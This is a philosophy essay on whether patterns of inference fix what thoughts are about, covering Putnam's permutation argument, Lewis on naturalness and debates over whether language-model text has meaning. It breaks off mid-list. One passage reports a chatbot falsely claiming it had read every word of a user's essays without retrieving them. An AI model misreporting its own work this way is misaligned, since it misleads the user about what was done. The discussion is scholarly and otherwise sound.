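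Some theorists reply that Ben is also disposed to correct himself when he checks his work. Others object that two people could share all their dispositions, including those to correct themselves, and still mean different functions. Another reply appeals to idealisation: physicists describe how bodies would fall without friction, and perhaps we could describe how Ben would add without tiredness or lapses of memory. But it is hard to say which conditions are ideal. If we define them as conditions in which he would give the correct sum, we are assuming that he means plus. If we require only that he is rested and has plenty of paper, he may still forget to carry the one. Brandom can say that Ben ought to answer 125 whatever he is disposed to do. But Brandom then has to explain why the community's norm is to add and not to quadd, since its members have also done only a finite number of sums.

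Block notes that every naturalistic theory of reference faces some version of this problem. Conceptual role theorists must explain mistaken inferences as well as mistaken applications of words. For example, many people commit the gambler's fallacy and think that a coin is more likely to land tails after a run of heads. Is that inference part of what they mean by "likely"? Block left the question open in 1986, and in 1997 he still described conceptual role semantics as more of a framework than a theory.

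### Roles for those who believe and want things

All these versions of the theory describe roles in terms of attitudes. Harman's rule for "and" concerns what a thinker accepts and rejects. Field's definition uses the thinker's degrees of belief. Block includes decision-making, so the thinker's desires also matter. In Brandom's version, speakers commit themselves to claims.

This needn't be circular. Block separates the question of what makes a state a belief rather than a desire from the question of what makes it a belief that snow melts rather than that grass grows. A functionalist, who defines mental states by what they do, can answer the first question without mentioning any particular content. Philosophers often picture a belief box and a desire box, each containing internal sentences. If THE DOOR IS SHUT is in Anna's belief box, she stays in her chair. If it is in her desire box and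 THE DOOR IS OPEN is in her belief box, she gets up. A functionalist can describe in general how sentences in the two boxes lead to action, and then use the roles of particular symbols to explain what the sentences mean.

But something in the system has to function as the belief and desire boxes do. Block describes a computer that converts "3 + 4" into binary numerals, calculates 111 and displays "7". The plus sign has a regular role in what the machine computes, but the machine doesn't accept or want anything, so it is unclear whether this role is conceptual or only computational. The same uncertainty applies to a neuron in V1, which affects what a person sees and does without drawing any inferences.

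Block said in 1986 that he would accept a theory of human meaning, even one that didn't apply to every possible thinker. He also thought that if such a theory is true of people, then a machine with the same functional organisation would have contentful states too. Neither claim settles whether the theory applies to a system that resembles people in some of its reasoning but may have no beliefs or desires. Anyone who applies it to a language model, as Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill have done, must either find something in the model that counts as accepting and inferring, or show that a state can have a conceptual role without them.

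## Whether a pattern of roles can fix what a state is about

Conceptual role semantics is most plausible for words like "and", whose meaning seems to consist entirely in two rules of inference. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the rules are not enough even here. They grant, for the sake of argument, that this account of "and" is right and that a language model's inputs and outputs conform to both rules. But they object that the rules are only templates until we know what *p* and *q* stand for. If *p* and *q* stand for propositions, which can be true or false, the rules describe conjunction, but many other things have the same structure.

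One example is an AND-gate, an electronic component with two inputs and one output. The output is 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The 1 and 0 might stand for on and off, bright and dim, or high and low voltage. A gate like this could start a fan when two switches are down, and nobody would think it was asserting a conjunction. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a system that conforms to the rules for "and" expresses conjunction only if the items joined by "and" already have propositional content.

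A conceptual role theorist can agree with part of this. Harman's rule for "and" is about thoughts that a thinker accepts, and a fan circuit doesn't accept anything. But the theorist then has to explain what makes a state an acceptance.

### The same gate as "or"

*The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes a gate that responds to two ranges of voltage, low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) and high (1.0 to 1.5 volts). Its output is high if both inputs are high, and low otherwise. If high voltage stands for truth, the gate computes "and". But if low voltage stands for truth, the output is true whenever at least one input is true, so the same gate computes "or".

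| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high is 1: "and" | If low is 1: "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Nothing about the gate favours either reading. Logicians call "and" and "or" duals, because swapping 1s and 0s throughout turns the truth table for one into the truth table for the other. "Not" stays the same under this swap, and so does any circuit built entirely from parts that stay the same. But Fresco and colleagues think circuits whose function depends on the reading are very common.

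Pruss (2020) points out that the exchange also changes arithmetic. Suppose a circuit adds four-digit binary numbers. Given 0011 (3) and 0100 (4), it produces 0111 (7). Someone who reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 will see 1100 (12) and 1011 (11) going in and 1000 (8) coming out. On this reading, the circuit computes *x* + *y* + 1 and drops anything that doesn't fit into four digits (12 + 11 + 1 = 24, and 24 − 16 = 8). This puzzle would remain even if we knew what the circuit does with every possible input, whereas Kripke's puzzle about plus and quus depended on Ben's having done only a finite number of sums.

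An engineer can settle whether a gate computes "and" or "or" by deciding which voltage to label 1, but then the gate's content is derived. If the meaning of "and" in Anna's thinking is underived, something about Anna has to fix it, as the engineer's label does for the gate. Saying only that she accepts some thoughts and rejects others isn't enough, because swapping acceptance and rejection throughout her thinking would also turn "and" into "or". The theorist also has to say what makes one of these states acceptance.

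### Shuffling the world

Names and predicates have a similar problem, and for them the number of alternative readings is enormous. Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument for this, most fully in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981).

Let *D* be the collection of all the things there are. An interpretation *I* assigns each name a thing in *D* and each predicate the set of things it applies to. Let π be a permutation of *D*, a rule that moves each thing to a place in *D* so that no two things end up in the same place and no place stays empty. Now define a new interpretation *I*′:

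*I*′(*a*) = π(*I*(*a*)) for each name *a*,

*I*′(*F*) = {π(*d*) : *d* is in *I*(*F*)} for each predicate *F*.

The sentence "*a* is *F*" is true on *I*′ if and only if π(*I*(*a*)) is in *I*′(*F*). Since π never sends two things to the same place, this happens if and only if *I*(*a*) is in *I*(*F*), which means the sentence is true on *I*. "Everything is *F*" also keeps its truth value, because *I*′(*F*) contains all of *D* exactly when *I*(*F*) does. So do the sentences we build from these with "and", "or" and "not". Predicates that relate two things work the same way, with pairs in place of single things.

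Suppose only three things exist: a cat called Felix, a dog called Rex and the volcano Etna. Suppose also that only Felix purrs. Let π send Felix to Rex, Rex to Etna, and Etna to Felix.

| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Shuffled interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Felix" | Felix | Rex |
| "Rex" | Rex | Etna |
| "Etna" | Etna | Felix |
| "purrs" | applies to Felix only | applies to Rex only |
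| "Felix purrs" | true | true |
| "Rex purrs" | false | false |
| "Etna purrs" | false | false |
| "Something purrs" | true | true |

One might reply that a sentence's content includes what would make it true in other circumstances, not only whether it is true now. Putnam therefore gave an example that preserves this too. Suppose "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees whenever a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree. If a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, the words refer to cats and mats as usual. In all other circumstances, both refer to quarks. Then "A cat is on a mat" is true in exactly the same circumstances as before, even though in the actual world it is about cherries.

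Putnam didn't believe that our words are as indeterminate as this. PhilPapers' *The model theoretic argument* explains that he was trying to reduce to absurdity the position of metaphysical realists, who hold that even an ideal theory of the world might be false. If any interpretation that makes a theory true is a correct one, then almost no theory can be false. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, says the only exceptions are theories that contradict themselves and theories that need more things than the world contains. Lewis rejects Putnam's conclusion as incredible, but he thinks the argument shows that something besides making our theories true must determine what our words refer to.

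### Newman's objection

Lewis credits the mathematician Max Newman with an earlier version of the argument. Bertrand Russell claimed in 1927 that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern its relations form, and not what those relations are. Newman replied in 1928 using a theorem of logic, which Votsis explains in *Is Structure Not Enough*. If a collection has enough members for a given structure, then some relations among its members have that structure.

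For example, suppose that one state in Anna's head leads to a second, which leads to a third. In logic, any set of ordered pairs is a relation, so the pairs ⟨Napoleon, Moon⟩ and ⟨Moon, teaspoon⟩ form a relation with the same shape as the path through Anna's three states. There are 2⁹ = 512 relations on Napoleon, the Moon and the teaspoon, and six of them have this shape. If we knew only that some part of the world contained a relation of this shape, we could conclude only that it contained at least three things.

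Short-armed conceptual roles have the same problem. However many of Anna's inferences we record, we get only a network of connections between states, which matches some network of relations among any things that are numerous enough. Field's definition has this problem too, because his roles are patterns of numbers attached to pairs of sentences, and reassigning what the sentences are about doesn't change the numbers. Twin Earth had already shown that the same internal roles can fit two similar liquids. Newman's theorem shows that the things need not be similar, so the roles could also fit cherries or prime numbers.

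Block replied to Fodor and Lepore that a word's role determines how it refers, for instance through a causal chain. Toribio (1997), in *Twin Pleas*, objects that this only tells us which *theory* of reference is correct for the word, and that we still need an account of how the thinker's abilities connect her with one thing rather than another. This seems right, though Block could reply that he always left that account to his second factor.

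Interpretationists face the same argument if their only constraint is that what a speaker holds true should mostly be true. A shuffled interpretation makes the same sentences true as the ordinary one, so this kind of charity gives no reason to prefer either. In *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, Williams (2007) calls the argument a fundamental challenge to interpretationism. Even if an interpreter matches every sentence with the circumstances that would make it true, she still has countless ways to assign meanings to the individual words. She needs a further standard, and philosophers have proposed several.

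### Natural properties

Lewis looks for the further standard in the things we refer to. Most sets of things are miscellaneous, but a few correspond to real similarities in nature. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, use negative charge as an example of a highly natural property. The property of either having a negative charge or belonging to a spoon is much less natural. On Lewis's view, the correct interpretation is the one that best balances making our theories true against assigning natural properties to our predicates. The shuffled meaning of "purrs" looks harmless in a world with only three things, but in the real world the shuffle might map purring cats to a mixture of teaspoons, puddles and stars. An interpretation that assigned this mixture to "purrs" would score very badly on naturalness.

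Naturalness comes in degrees. Lewis expects physicists to discover the most natural properties, such as mass and charge, and he counts other properties as more natural the more simply we can define them in terms of these. People had words for cats and sticks long before they had words for the properties of quarks. Lewis explains this by saying that the correct interpretation does best on balance, so it needn't assign the most natural properties.

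Putnam answers any proposal like this by arguing that "natural" is one more word in our theory. We can reinterpret it along with the rest, so the sentence "Our words refer to natural properties" will come out true on a shuffled interpretation too. Lewis replies that the constraint requires an interpretation to assign properties that *are* natural, whatever the word "natural" means. Making a sentence about naturalness true isn't enough. This reply is convincing, and it also defends other constraints, including causal ones, against the same objection.

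In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), Lewis applied the idea to plus and quus. Quadding is less natural than adding because it means doing one thing with small numbers and something else with large ones. So if Ben's thoughts and actions fit adding and quadding equally well, he means addition by default. He could decide to quadd, but he would have to think or say something that fitted addition worse.

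This reply doesn't assume any prior content. Electrons resembled one another before there were thinkers, and Lewis denies that our interest in a property makes it natural. But the reply relies on controversial metaphysics, which some philosophers, according to Dorr and Hawthorne, see as a grave turn for the worse. Interpretationists can easily include naturalness among their standards for scoring interpretations, although Lewis added it only in the early 1980s, according to *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*. Conceptual role theorists can use it too, but only if they admit that something besides a state's role helps determine what the state is about.

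Naturalness also leaves some questions open. "Or" doesn't seem any less natural than "and", so we can't use naturalness to decide which of them the gate computes. If Rex has a neighbour called Max who is also a dog, a shuffle that swaps the two leaves the set of dogs unchanged, and neither dog is a more natural referent than the other. Lewis himself wasn't sure how much indeterminacy would remain.

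### Causes outside the thinker

Anna's word "Rex" presumably refers to Rex and not to Max because she got it from people who were talking about Rex. Long-armed roles include facts like this, so they rule out the shuffled interpretation above, because what Anna says about Etna traces back to a volcano, not a cat.

Nimtz (2005) argues that even philosophers who base meaning on observable speech, as Quine and Davidson do, can appeal to such connections. People make some utterances only in certain situations, or in response to a certain part of one, and how they use words depends on what causes them to speak. Nimtz concludes that only rather exceptional shuffles fit all these facts.

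Connections to the outside can also distinguish "and" from "or". *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* discusses a device that links two sensors to a mechanical arm. We would call the device an AND-gate if the arm moves only when both sensors are stimulated, and an OR-gate if it moves when either is. Fresco and colleagues' gate could serve as either. Suppose a stimulated sensor sends a high voltage to the gate, and a high output moves the arm. Then the arm moves only if both sensors are stimulated. We can change the gate's long-armed role without changing the gate itself by reversing both connections, so that a stimulated sensor sends a low voltage and a low output moves the arm. Then stimulating one sensor is enough to move the arm.

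Causal relations themselves involve no content, but a thought has too many causes for causation alone to fix what it is about. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye observe, not every effect represents its cause. When Anna sees Rex and thinks about him, both the dog and the image on her retina cause her thought, just as the table was only one cause of the word "table" in Davidson's example. Her inferences may help to choose among these causes. She infers that what she is thinking about is furry and needs feeding, which is true of the dog but not of the retinal image. But this works only if her concepts of fur and food already have their contents, so a theorist would have to explain many concepts together. The theorist, like Harman, would also have to say which causes are normal without mentioning what Anna means.

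It is less clear which theory this reply belongs to. Harman included relations to the world in his theory from the start, while Block assigned them to a separate factor. Both versions connect Anna's thought to Rex in particular through a relation that a causal-informational theorist would also cite. The inferences contribute something, but they could not have made the connection by themselves. Interpretationists can include the same relations among the facts *F* that an interpretation has to fit. But if those relations alone determine what a thought is about, the interpretation plays no part in determining it.

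### Rational action

Interpretationists usually require an interpretation to give a thinker true beliefs and also to make sense of her actions in light of her beliefs and desires. The second requirement helps to identify a word that means "and". Suppose Ben needs both a ticket and a passport to board a ferry, and he leaves for the harbour only when he accepts the sentence "I have my ticket *blen* I have my passport". If "blen" meant "or", he would be willing to leave with only one of them, which would be foolish. His actions therefore favour reading "blen" as "and".

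We could still exchange acceptance and rejection by describing Ben as *rejecting* the sentence "I lack my ticket or I lack my passport". This description replaces "and" with "or" and having with lacking, but on both descriptions Ben thinks that he has both documents. They are equivalent, like the same temperature given in Celsius and Fahrenheit. So the exchange that turned "and" into "or" misdescribes Ben only if we fail to make the matching changes everywhere else.

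Rational action helps much less to determine what Ben thinks about the rest of the world. The example of Sally and the rock showed how a perverse interpretation can fit a single action, and in 1983 Lewis gave a general method for constructing such cases. He treated a thinker's attitudes as probabilities and values attached to possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Two worlds are *equivalent* for a thinker if her evidence and behaviour are the same in both. Lewis showed that exchanging the probabilities and values of equivalent worlds produces a new interpretation that predicts the same behaviour from the same evidence.

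For example, suppose Anna is choosing between walking home and taking the bus. On the ordinary interpretation, she is 99% sure that the places no one will ever observe are much like the places she knows, and she gives a 1% chance to their being full of suffering. If those places are ordinary, walking is worth 10 to her and the bus is worth 6. If they are full of suffering, walking is worth −90 and the bus −94. So

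value of walking = 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−90) = 9,

value of the bus = 0.99 × 6 + 0.01 × (−94) = 5,

and she walks. Now exchange the two possibilities. Anna is 99% sure that the unobserved places are full of suffering, and is pleased about it, while she dreads the 1% chance that they are ordinary. Walking is still worth 9 and the bus is still worth 5. She will never see those places, so no evidence could lead her to act differently on the two interpretations.

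Lewis concludes that an interpreter must also attribute beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone who has lived Anna's life. He thinks this requirement reintroduces natural properties. Someone who has seen many green emeralds can reasonably expect the next one to be green, but not to be "grue", a word the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented for things that are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, and Lewis relies on naturalness to explain why only the first expectation is reasonable.

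Interpretationism has included requirements of rationality from the beginning, and conceptual role theorists who include decision-making can use them too. The weaker requirements, consistency and sensible choice, don't assume prior content, but they don't rule out Lewis's exchanges. The stronger requirement of reasonable belief rules out many more interpretations, but it does assume prior content, because what a thinker can reasonably believe depends on her evidence, and therefore on the content of her perceptions.

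### Accepting indeterminacy

Some philosophers accept that there is often no fact about what a word refers to. Quine imagined a linguist who hears "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean *rabbit*, *undetached part of a rabbit* or *brief stage in the life of a rabbit*, because whenever one of these is present, so are the others. Quine held that the linguist could make any of these meanings fit all the evidence by adjusting how he translates words like "same" and "another", and that there is no further fact about which meaning is right. Naturalness gives little help in choosing between them, since Lewis thinks rabbit parts and rabbit stages are at most slightly less eligible than rabbits.

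Davidson goes just as far. Williams (2012), in *Davidson on reference*, describes an odd tension in how Davidson treats reference. Reference is essential to his explanation of how people can learn a language, because they understand new sentences through the words in them. Yet Davidson says that its only function is to help state the conditions under which whole sentences are true. On this view, if two assignments of things to words yield the same truth conditions, both are correct. Dennett's indeterminacy also affects beliefs, since his two interpreters disagreed about what a woman believed and even about what she would do.

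This reply adds nothing, so it can't presuppose prior content, and it has been part of interpretationism since Quine. But how much a theorist gives up by accepting it depends on what else is already settled. Davidson can accept it because his interpreter connects whole sentences with circumstances, as she connects "tiva" with rain. It may then not matter much how a sentence's meaning is divided among its words. A theorist who relies on short-armed roles has no such connections. If she accepts all the indeterminacy that her theory leaves, she has to say that Anna's thought about the rain is no more about rain than about prime numbers, and so gives up explaining what thoughts are about.

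Lewis distinguishes this radical indeterminacy from a moderate kind that he thinks nobody should deny. His example, from Field, is the word "mass" in Newton's physics. Physicists now distinguish two quantities that fit what Newton said about mass about equally well, and there may be no fact about which one he was referring to. But the two are closely related physical quantities. An interpretationist can reasonably accept this much indeterminacy, but only if something else in her theory rules out the interpretation involving cherries.

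### What roles can supply

Some expressions keep their meaning under any permutation of the things in the world. "Is identical to" still relates each thing to itself, and "everything", "something" and "not" are also unaffected. With these words one can say how many things of some kind there are. For example, "At least two things purr" means that something purrs and something not identical to it also purrs. So a pattern of inferences might be enough to give a thinker logical concepts and some concepts of number. Lewis notes that Putnam exempts the logical words from reinterpretation without explaining why they are special. As the gate shows, these words need an explanation too, but it may be enough to say what makes a state an acceptance, in terms of how it leads to action.

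How far roles can fix content beyond logic depends on how we understand structure. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes two ways to take Russell's claim. On the first, we know only that there are some relations or other with a certain structure, so we know only how many things there are. On the second, we know the structure of the relations between objects, and that knowledge is far from trivial even if we don't know which objects they are.

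Settling which relation a word stands for can rule out many ways of assigning names to things. Suppose Anna accepts "Rex is heavier than Felix" and "Etna is heavier than Rex". There are six ways to assign the three names to the three things. If "heavier than" could stand for any relation, all six could make both sentences true. But suppose a causal connection, perhaps through Anna's experience of lifting things, has settled that "heavier than" is about weight. Then only the ordinary assignment makes both sentences true, because only it puts the three things in the right order. But the real world contains countless other sets of three things that differ in weight, so Anna would need more such connections, and more beliefs about how things are related, before her thoughts could be about these three in particular.

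Roles can therefore extend reference from a few concepts to many others, much as Chalmers's Sally used a concept of distance she got from perception to think about places she couldn't see. A theorist who explains content this way doesn't have to connect every concept directly with the world, but she must connect some of them by other means, because short-armed roles can't supply those first connections.

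## What gives a language model's text its meaning

A theory of thought has to explain how a thinker's first concepts connect with the world. Words on a page don't need their own connection to the world if they can get one through the people who speak the language, as the words on a photocopy do. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model's text can get one this way too. Much of the disagreement is about whether someone has to mean something by a sentence for it to mean anything.

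### The argument from intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue as follows:

1. A piece of text has a literal meaning only if its producer has certain intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models don't have them.
3. So the text that language models produce is meaningless.

To support step 1, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a woman called Sita who says "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks she has seen the flying mammal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Her listeners will naturally take her to mean a cricket bat, and on that reading her sentence is true. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge what she said false. If so, her intention settles which kind of bat she was talking about, even though her listeners have good reason to understand her differently.

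Many other expressions don't fully determine what the speaker means. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. If Malik is 130 centimetres tall, he is tall for a five-year-old but short for a human being, so the truth of "Malik is quite tall" depends on which comparison the speaker has in mind.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models can't use even unambiguous words meaningfully, because no string of letters has a meaning by nature and people could have used any string in countless ways. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English but is about footwear in Canadian English, so a speaker has to be following one set of conventions rather than another. She needn't do this consciously. Someone who understands both meanings of "bat" has two concepts, and her intention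 can consist in one of them leading her to say the word.

They give several reasons for step 2. Tokens are often meaningless pieces of words. The same kind of network can process images, brain scans or protein sequences, so nothing marks its vectors as standing for words. Developers train a language model to predict tokens, so any beliefs it acquired would be about tokens. And because a program picks each token partly at random, the same question can get inconsistent answers.

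Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain why the text seems meaningful by comparing it with an ant's trail that happens to spell out Sita's sentence in the sand. A passer-by may read the trail automatically, in effect pretending that a competent speaker of English wrote it. They call the result "ersatz" meaning. If a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with a sentence about bats, readers assume that "bat" stands for the animal, because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant and false. They may learn something this way. But on this view, a reader who thought of cricket bats would not have misunderstood the sentence, because it had no meaning.

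### How a model encodes "bat"

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also claim that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the word means the animal or the equipment. This is true of the input embedding, the vector that first replaces the token. But the later activations for "bat" will differ between "The cave was home to a bat" and "The umpire handed him a bat", as they did for "bank".

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, describe how training produces such differences. Their example is "racket", which can mean a noise or a piece of sports equipment. At first, the vectors for different occurrences of the word vary slightly and at random. Some occurrences are near words like "tennis" and "serve", while others are near "din" and "banging". As training makes the model better at predicting these neighbouring words, it pushes the two groups of vectors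 apart. Stone and Stojnić cite studies of BERT, an early language model from Google, as strong evidence that models distinguish word senses in this way.

When a model produces "bat", it computes the word's probability from the activation at the preceding token. That activation also depends on the earlier text, so a question about flying mammals and a question about cricket can lead to the same word through different internal states.

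This weakens the argument on its own terms, since it required only that one of two internal items lead Sita to say "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that neither activation represents an animal or a piece of equipment, because vectors, like the voltages in an AND-gate, have many possible interpretations. Differences between vectors don't solve that problem. But English already has one word "bat" for the animal and another for the equipment, so the only thing left to settle is which of the two the model has produced. A difference between two internal states might settle this even if neither state is about anything.

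Some of the other reasons for step 2 are also weak. Stone and Stojnić point out that human listeners have to divide a continuous sound into words, and may have to choose between "I want a racket" and "I want to rack it". The same kind of network can learn from proteins, but one trained on English will have very different parameters. The point about training is harder to answer. Stone and Stojnić reject step 1 rather than step 2, and they themselves doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions, partly because developers train them to produce text that raters prefer, whatever it conveys.

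### Saying what one didn't intend

Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae" by a slip of the tongue. Stone and Stojnić observe that her answer is false, not meaningless, although she never intended to use the word "rats". They conclude that which word a speaker has produced depends on which item her speech system selected from her mental vocabulary. An item is for a particular word because a chain of causes links it to that word's origin. "Racket" the equipment goes back through French to Arabic, and "racket" the noise goes back to Middle English. Once someone has produced a word, the conventions of the language supply its meaning.

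The slip shows that people can produce a meaningful word without intending to use it. It doesn't show that a system with no intentions could do so, since the contestant was still trying to speak English. But it does suggest that the item Sita selected, rather than her intention, may explain her mistake. Both concerned the animal, so we can't tell from our judgement that she spoke falsely which of the two matters. A model may have something like the selected item even if it has no intentions.

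Pronouns are more difficult, but Stone and Stojnić argue that conventions also settle what they refer to. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Stanley if the sentence compares two similar actions, and to Phil if Liz was reacting to what he did. Such rules seem to override what the speaker wants. People find it odd to say that Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan and George W. Bush absolutely worships her, because the parallel makes "her" refer to Reagan, even though Thatcher would make better sense. This is good evidence that there are conventions for pronouns. But the sentence about Phil still has two readings, and conventions that allow both can't settle which one is right when a model produces the sentence. Stone and Stojnić could again appeal to the process that produced it, but they would need evidence that this process differs between the two readings.

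### Copies and new sentences

If a text can have meaning without its producer's intentions, it might get that meaning from its history. Lederman and Mahowald start with the example of a photocopier. A copy of a page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because the original page did. But language models often produce sentences that aren't in their training data, so Lederman and Mahowald compare several simpler programs to explain how new sentences could also inherit meaning.

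| Program | Do single words have meaning? | Do whole sentences have meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Copies long passages from its data | Yes | Yes, because it copies them whole |
| Picks each word at random, according to how common it is | Yes | No, because any sensible sentence is an accident |
| Picks each word by looking only at the one before | Yes | Probably not, if they are long |
| Copies sentences but replaces the names in them with other names | Yes | Yes, because it keeps the structure of the original |

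The last program might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, and perhaps nobody has thought of it before, but it is meaningful. Preserving grammar isn't always enough, since some grammatical sentences are nonsense, such as "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail." Lederman and Mahowald suggest that meaning depends on intelligibility, that is, on whether someone could understand the sentence by following the conventions of English. Language models trained on intelligible text produce intelligible text, and they would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. So a new sentence can inherit from earlier uses both the meanings of its words and the way they fit together.

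Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a photocopier preserves the meaning of a page, while a model is sensitive only to statistical patterns. If a community wrote the same sentences as English speakers but meant very different things by them, a model trained on their text would have the same parameters and output as one trained on English. This is probably right, but a photocopier would also make the same marks from one of their pages, and the copy would mean what their page meant. The example shows that a model's internal workings don't determine the meaning of its text, much as Twin Earth showed that what happens inside Anna doesn't determine what she means by "water". It leaves open whether the text can inherit a meaning.

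### Communities and causes

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a speaker can refer to something simply by belonging to a community that has a word for it. In their example, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye report it, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and tells her teacher. She had never heard of Giuseppe Peano before, and the only thing she believes about him is false, since Kurt Gödel proved the result. She has still said something about Peano, because she got the name from people who used it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen think that models can acquire names this way, because the training text consists of words with histories of meaningful use.

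The main objection comes from Saul Kripke, who held that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she heard it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and decides to use it for her pet aardvark, she isn't referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very undemanding, and that they know of no clear argument that models can't have it. Kripke's example also shows only that deciding to use a name in a new way breaks the chain. It might not show that someone who makes no such decision needs a further intention to continue it.

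Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever explain reference by causes alone. In their 2021 account, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye report it, a system can refer to the dominant source of a body of information it received in training. "Peano" in a model's text would refer to Peano because most of the information associated with the name comes from him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer were the main source of the model's vector for the name, a message telling another Muhammad his credit score would be about the boxer. Later activations can separate what the model has learned about different people. But a bank's customer may not appear in the training data at all, so Cappelen and Dever would also have to count information the model receives during the conversation.

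### The designers' purposes

The words on a station sign can mean that a train is late, even though nobody writes each announcement, because the sign's designers built it to display those words when the train is late. Lederman and Mahowald similarly describe a thermometer so precise that it shows a temperature nobody has thought about. The reading still refers to that temperature because the thermometer's maker intended every number to stand for the corresponding temperature. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* applies the same idea to chatbots.

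Stone and Stojnić think the comparison fails because no designer decided what a chatbot should express on a given occasion or which words it should use. The designers may well intend people to read the output as English. That general intention could settle whether "boot" belongs to British or Canadian English, but not which sense "bat" has in a sentence about a bat in the window.

Lederman and Mahowald have a different objection. Suppose two teams build the same model, one to measure how probable sentences are and the other as a chatbot. They think it would be odd if only the second team's model produced meaningful text. This objection isn't decisive, because derived content can depend on what people made something for. The walker's pencilled line and the accidental mark in her rucksack were also identical, and only the line represented a path.

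### Using a language that already exists

Grindrod thinks philosophers have often applied the wrong kind of theory to model text. They ask whether a model meets the conditions for having mental states with content, when they should ask whether it meets the conditions for using a word. These conditions may differ because language users can rely on a system that others have built. Grindrod cites Emma Borg's point that people may have needed intentions to establish a linguistic convention, without needing them each time they follow it.

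One theory Grindrod applies is Gareth Evans's account of names. Evans distinguished producers of a naming practice, who deal with the named thing directly and can add to what people know about it, from consumers, who only pass on what they have learned. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod thinks that models are consumers of every name they use, since they have stored much of the information that people associate with names and can rephrase or expand on it. Evans also required users of a name to intend to take part in a particular practice, mainly to deal with names that several things share. Grindrod leaves this requirement out and suggests that the later conversation could settle which thing a name refers to, just as we can presume that "bat" meant an animal if we read in the next sentence that the bat flew away.

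Ruth Millikan, whose theory is the other one, argues that words survive because their effects are useful to both speakers and hearers. A new occurrence of a word has its usual meaning if this usefulness helps to explain why someone or something reproduced the word. An ant's trail that resembles a sentence doesn't meet this condition, because the resemblance is a coincidence. A model's use of "bat" does, because the model produces the word from patterns in its training text, and those patterns exist because people found the word useful for talking about bats. Grindrod admits that this explanation differs from the one we would give for a person, since it depends on a massive analysis of how people have used words.

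### Pretending that a chatbot speaks

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that chatbot text has no literal meaning but has meaning in a game of make-believe that people play with it. An actor can stab Caesar with a banana, and the audience will imagine a dagger, regardless of why the farmer grew the banana. Chatbot text can be a prop in the same way, so users can treat it as speech without being confused.

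Mallory applies this to ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to parody a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. He thought the program had induced delusional thinking. Mallory argues that it makes more sense to suppose she was imagining a therapist, since she could do that while knowing there wasn't one.

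People can also learn about the real world from make-believe. Someone who imagines Italy as a boot can find the town of Crotone by looking at the arch of the foot. Similarly, a user who asks the voice assistant Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso can learn that it is Ouagadougou.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that readers pretend, so the two views differ more about how much of ordinary chatbot use the pretence explains than about meaning. Pretence plausibly explains what happens when a user asks a chatbot to play a lighthouse keeper. It is a less plausible explanation when someone looks up a train time and never thinks of a speaker. A make-believe account must also explain criticism of a chatbot's output. Stone and Stojnić discuss the writer Amanda Guinzburg, who asked ChatGPT to assess her essays in 2025. It produced the claim that it had read every word, though it hadn't retrieved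 the essays. Mallory could say that the claim is false within the make-believe, but it seems simpler to say that the sentence is false.

### A name that nobody has used before

A word can inherit a meaning only if an earlier use already had it. Lederman and Mahowald tested this limit with a guessing game. They asked GPT-4 to pick a real historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts without revealing who it was. GPT-4 produced the name "Marion Starlight". It wrote that Starlight was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet criticising the French monarchy and played a critical role in the French Revolution. It added that Starlight then became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre.

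If the model invented the name, nobody in the training data had used it for Robespierre, so there was no earlier reference to inherit. Lederman and Mahowald also describe a task in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names parts of it, and uses the names to describe it. They don't report a model's answer, but in 2024 they thought models could easily do this. Inheritance is even less likely in this case, because the things named didn't exist until the model drew them.

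Could the new names get their reference from people in some other way? Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

- *The people who rated the model's outputs.* Coelho Mollo and Millière emphasise this stage of training, but models that haven't gone through it also produce apparently meaningful text, and could probably play the game well enough.
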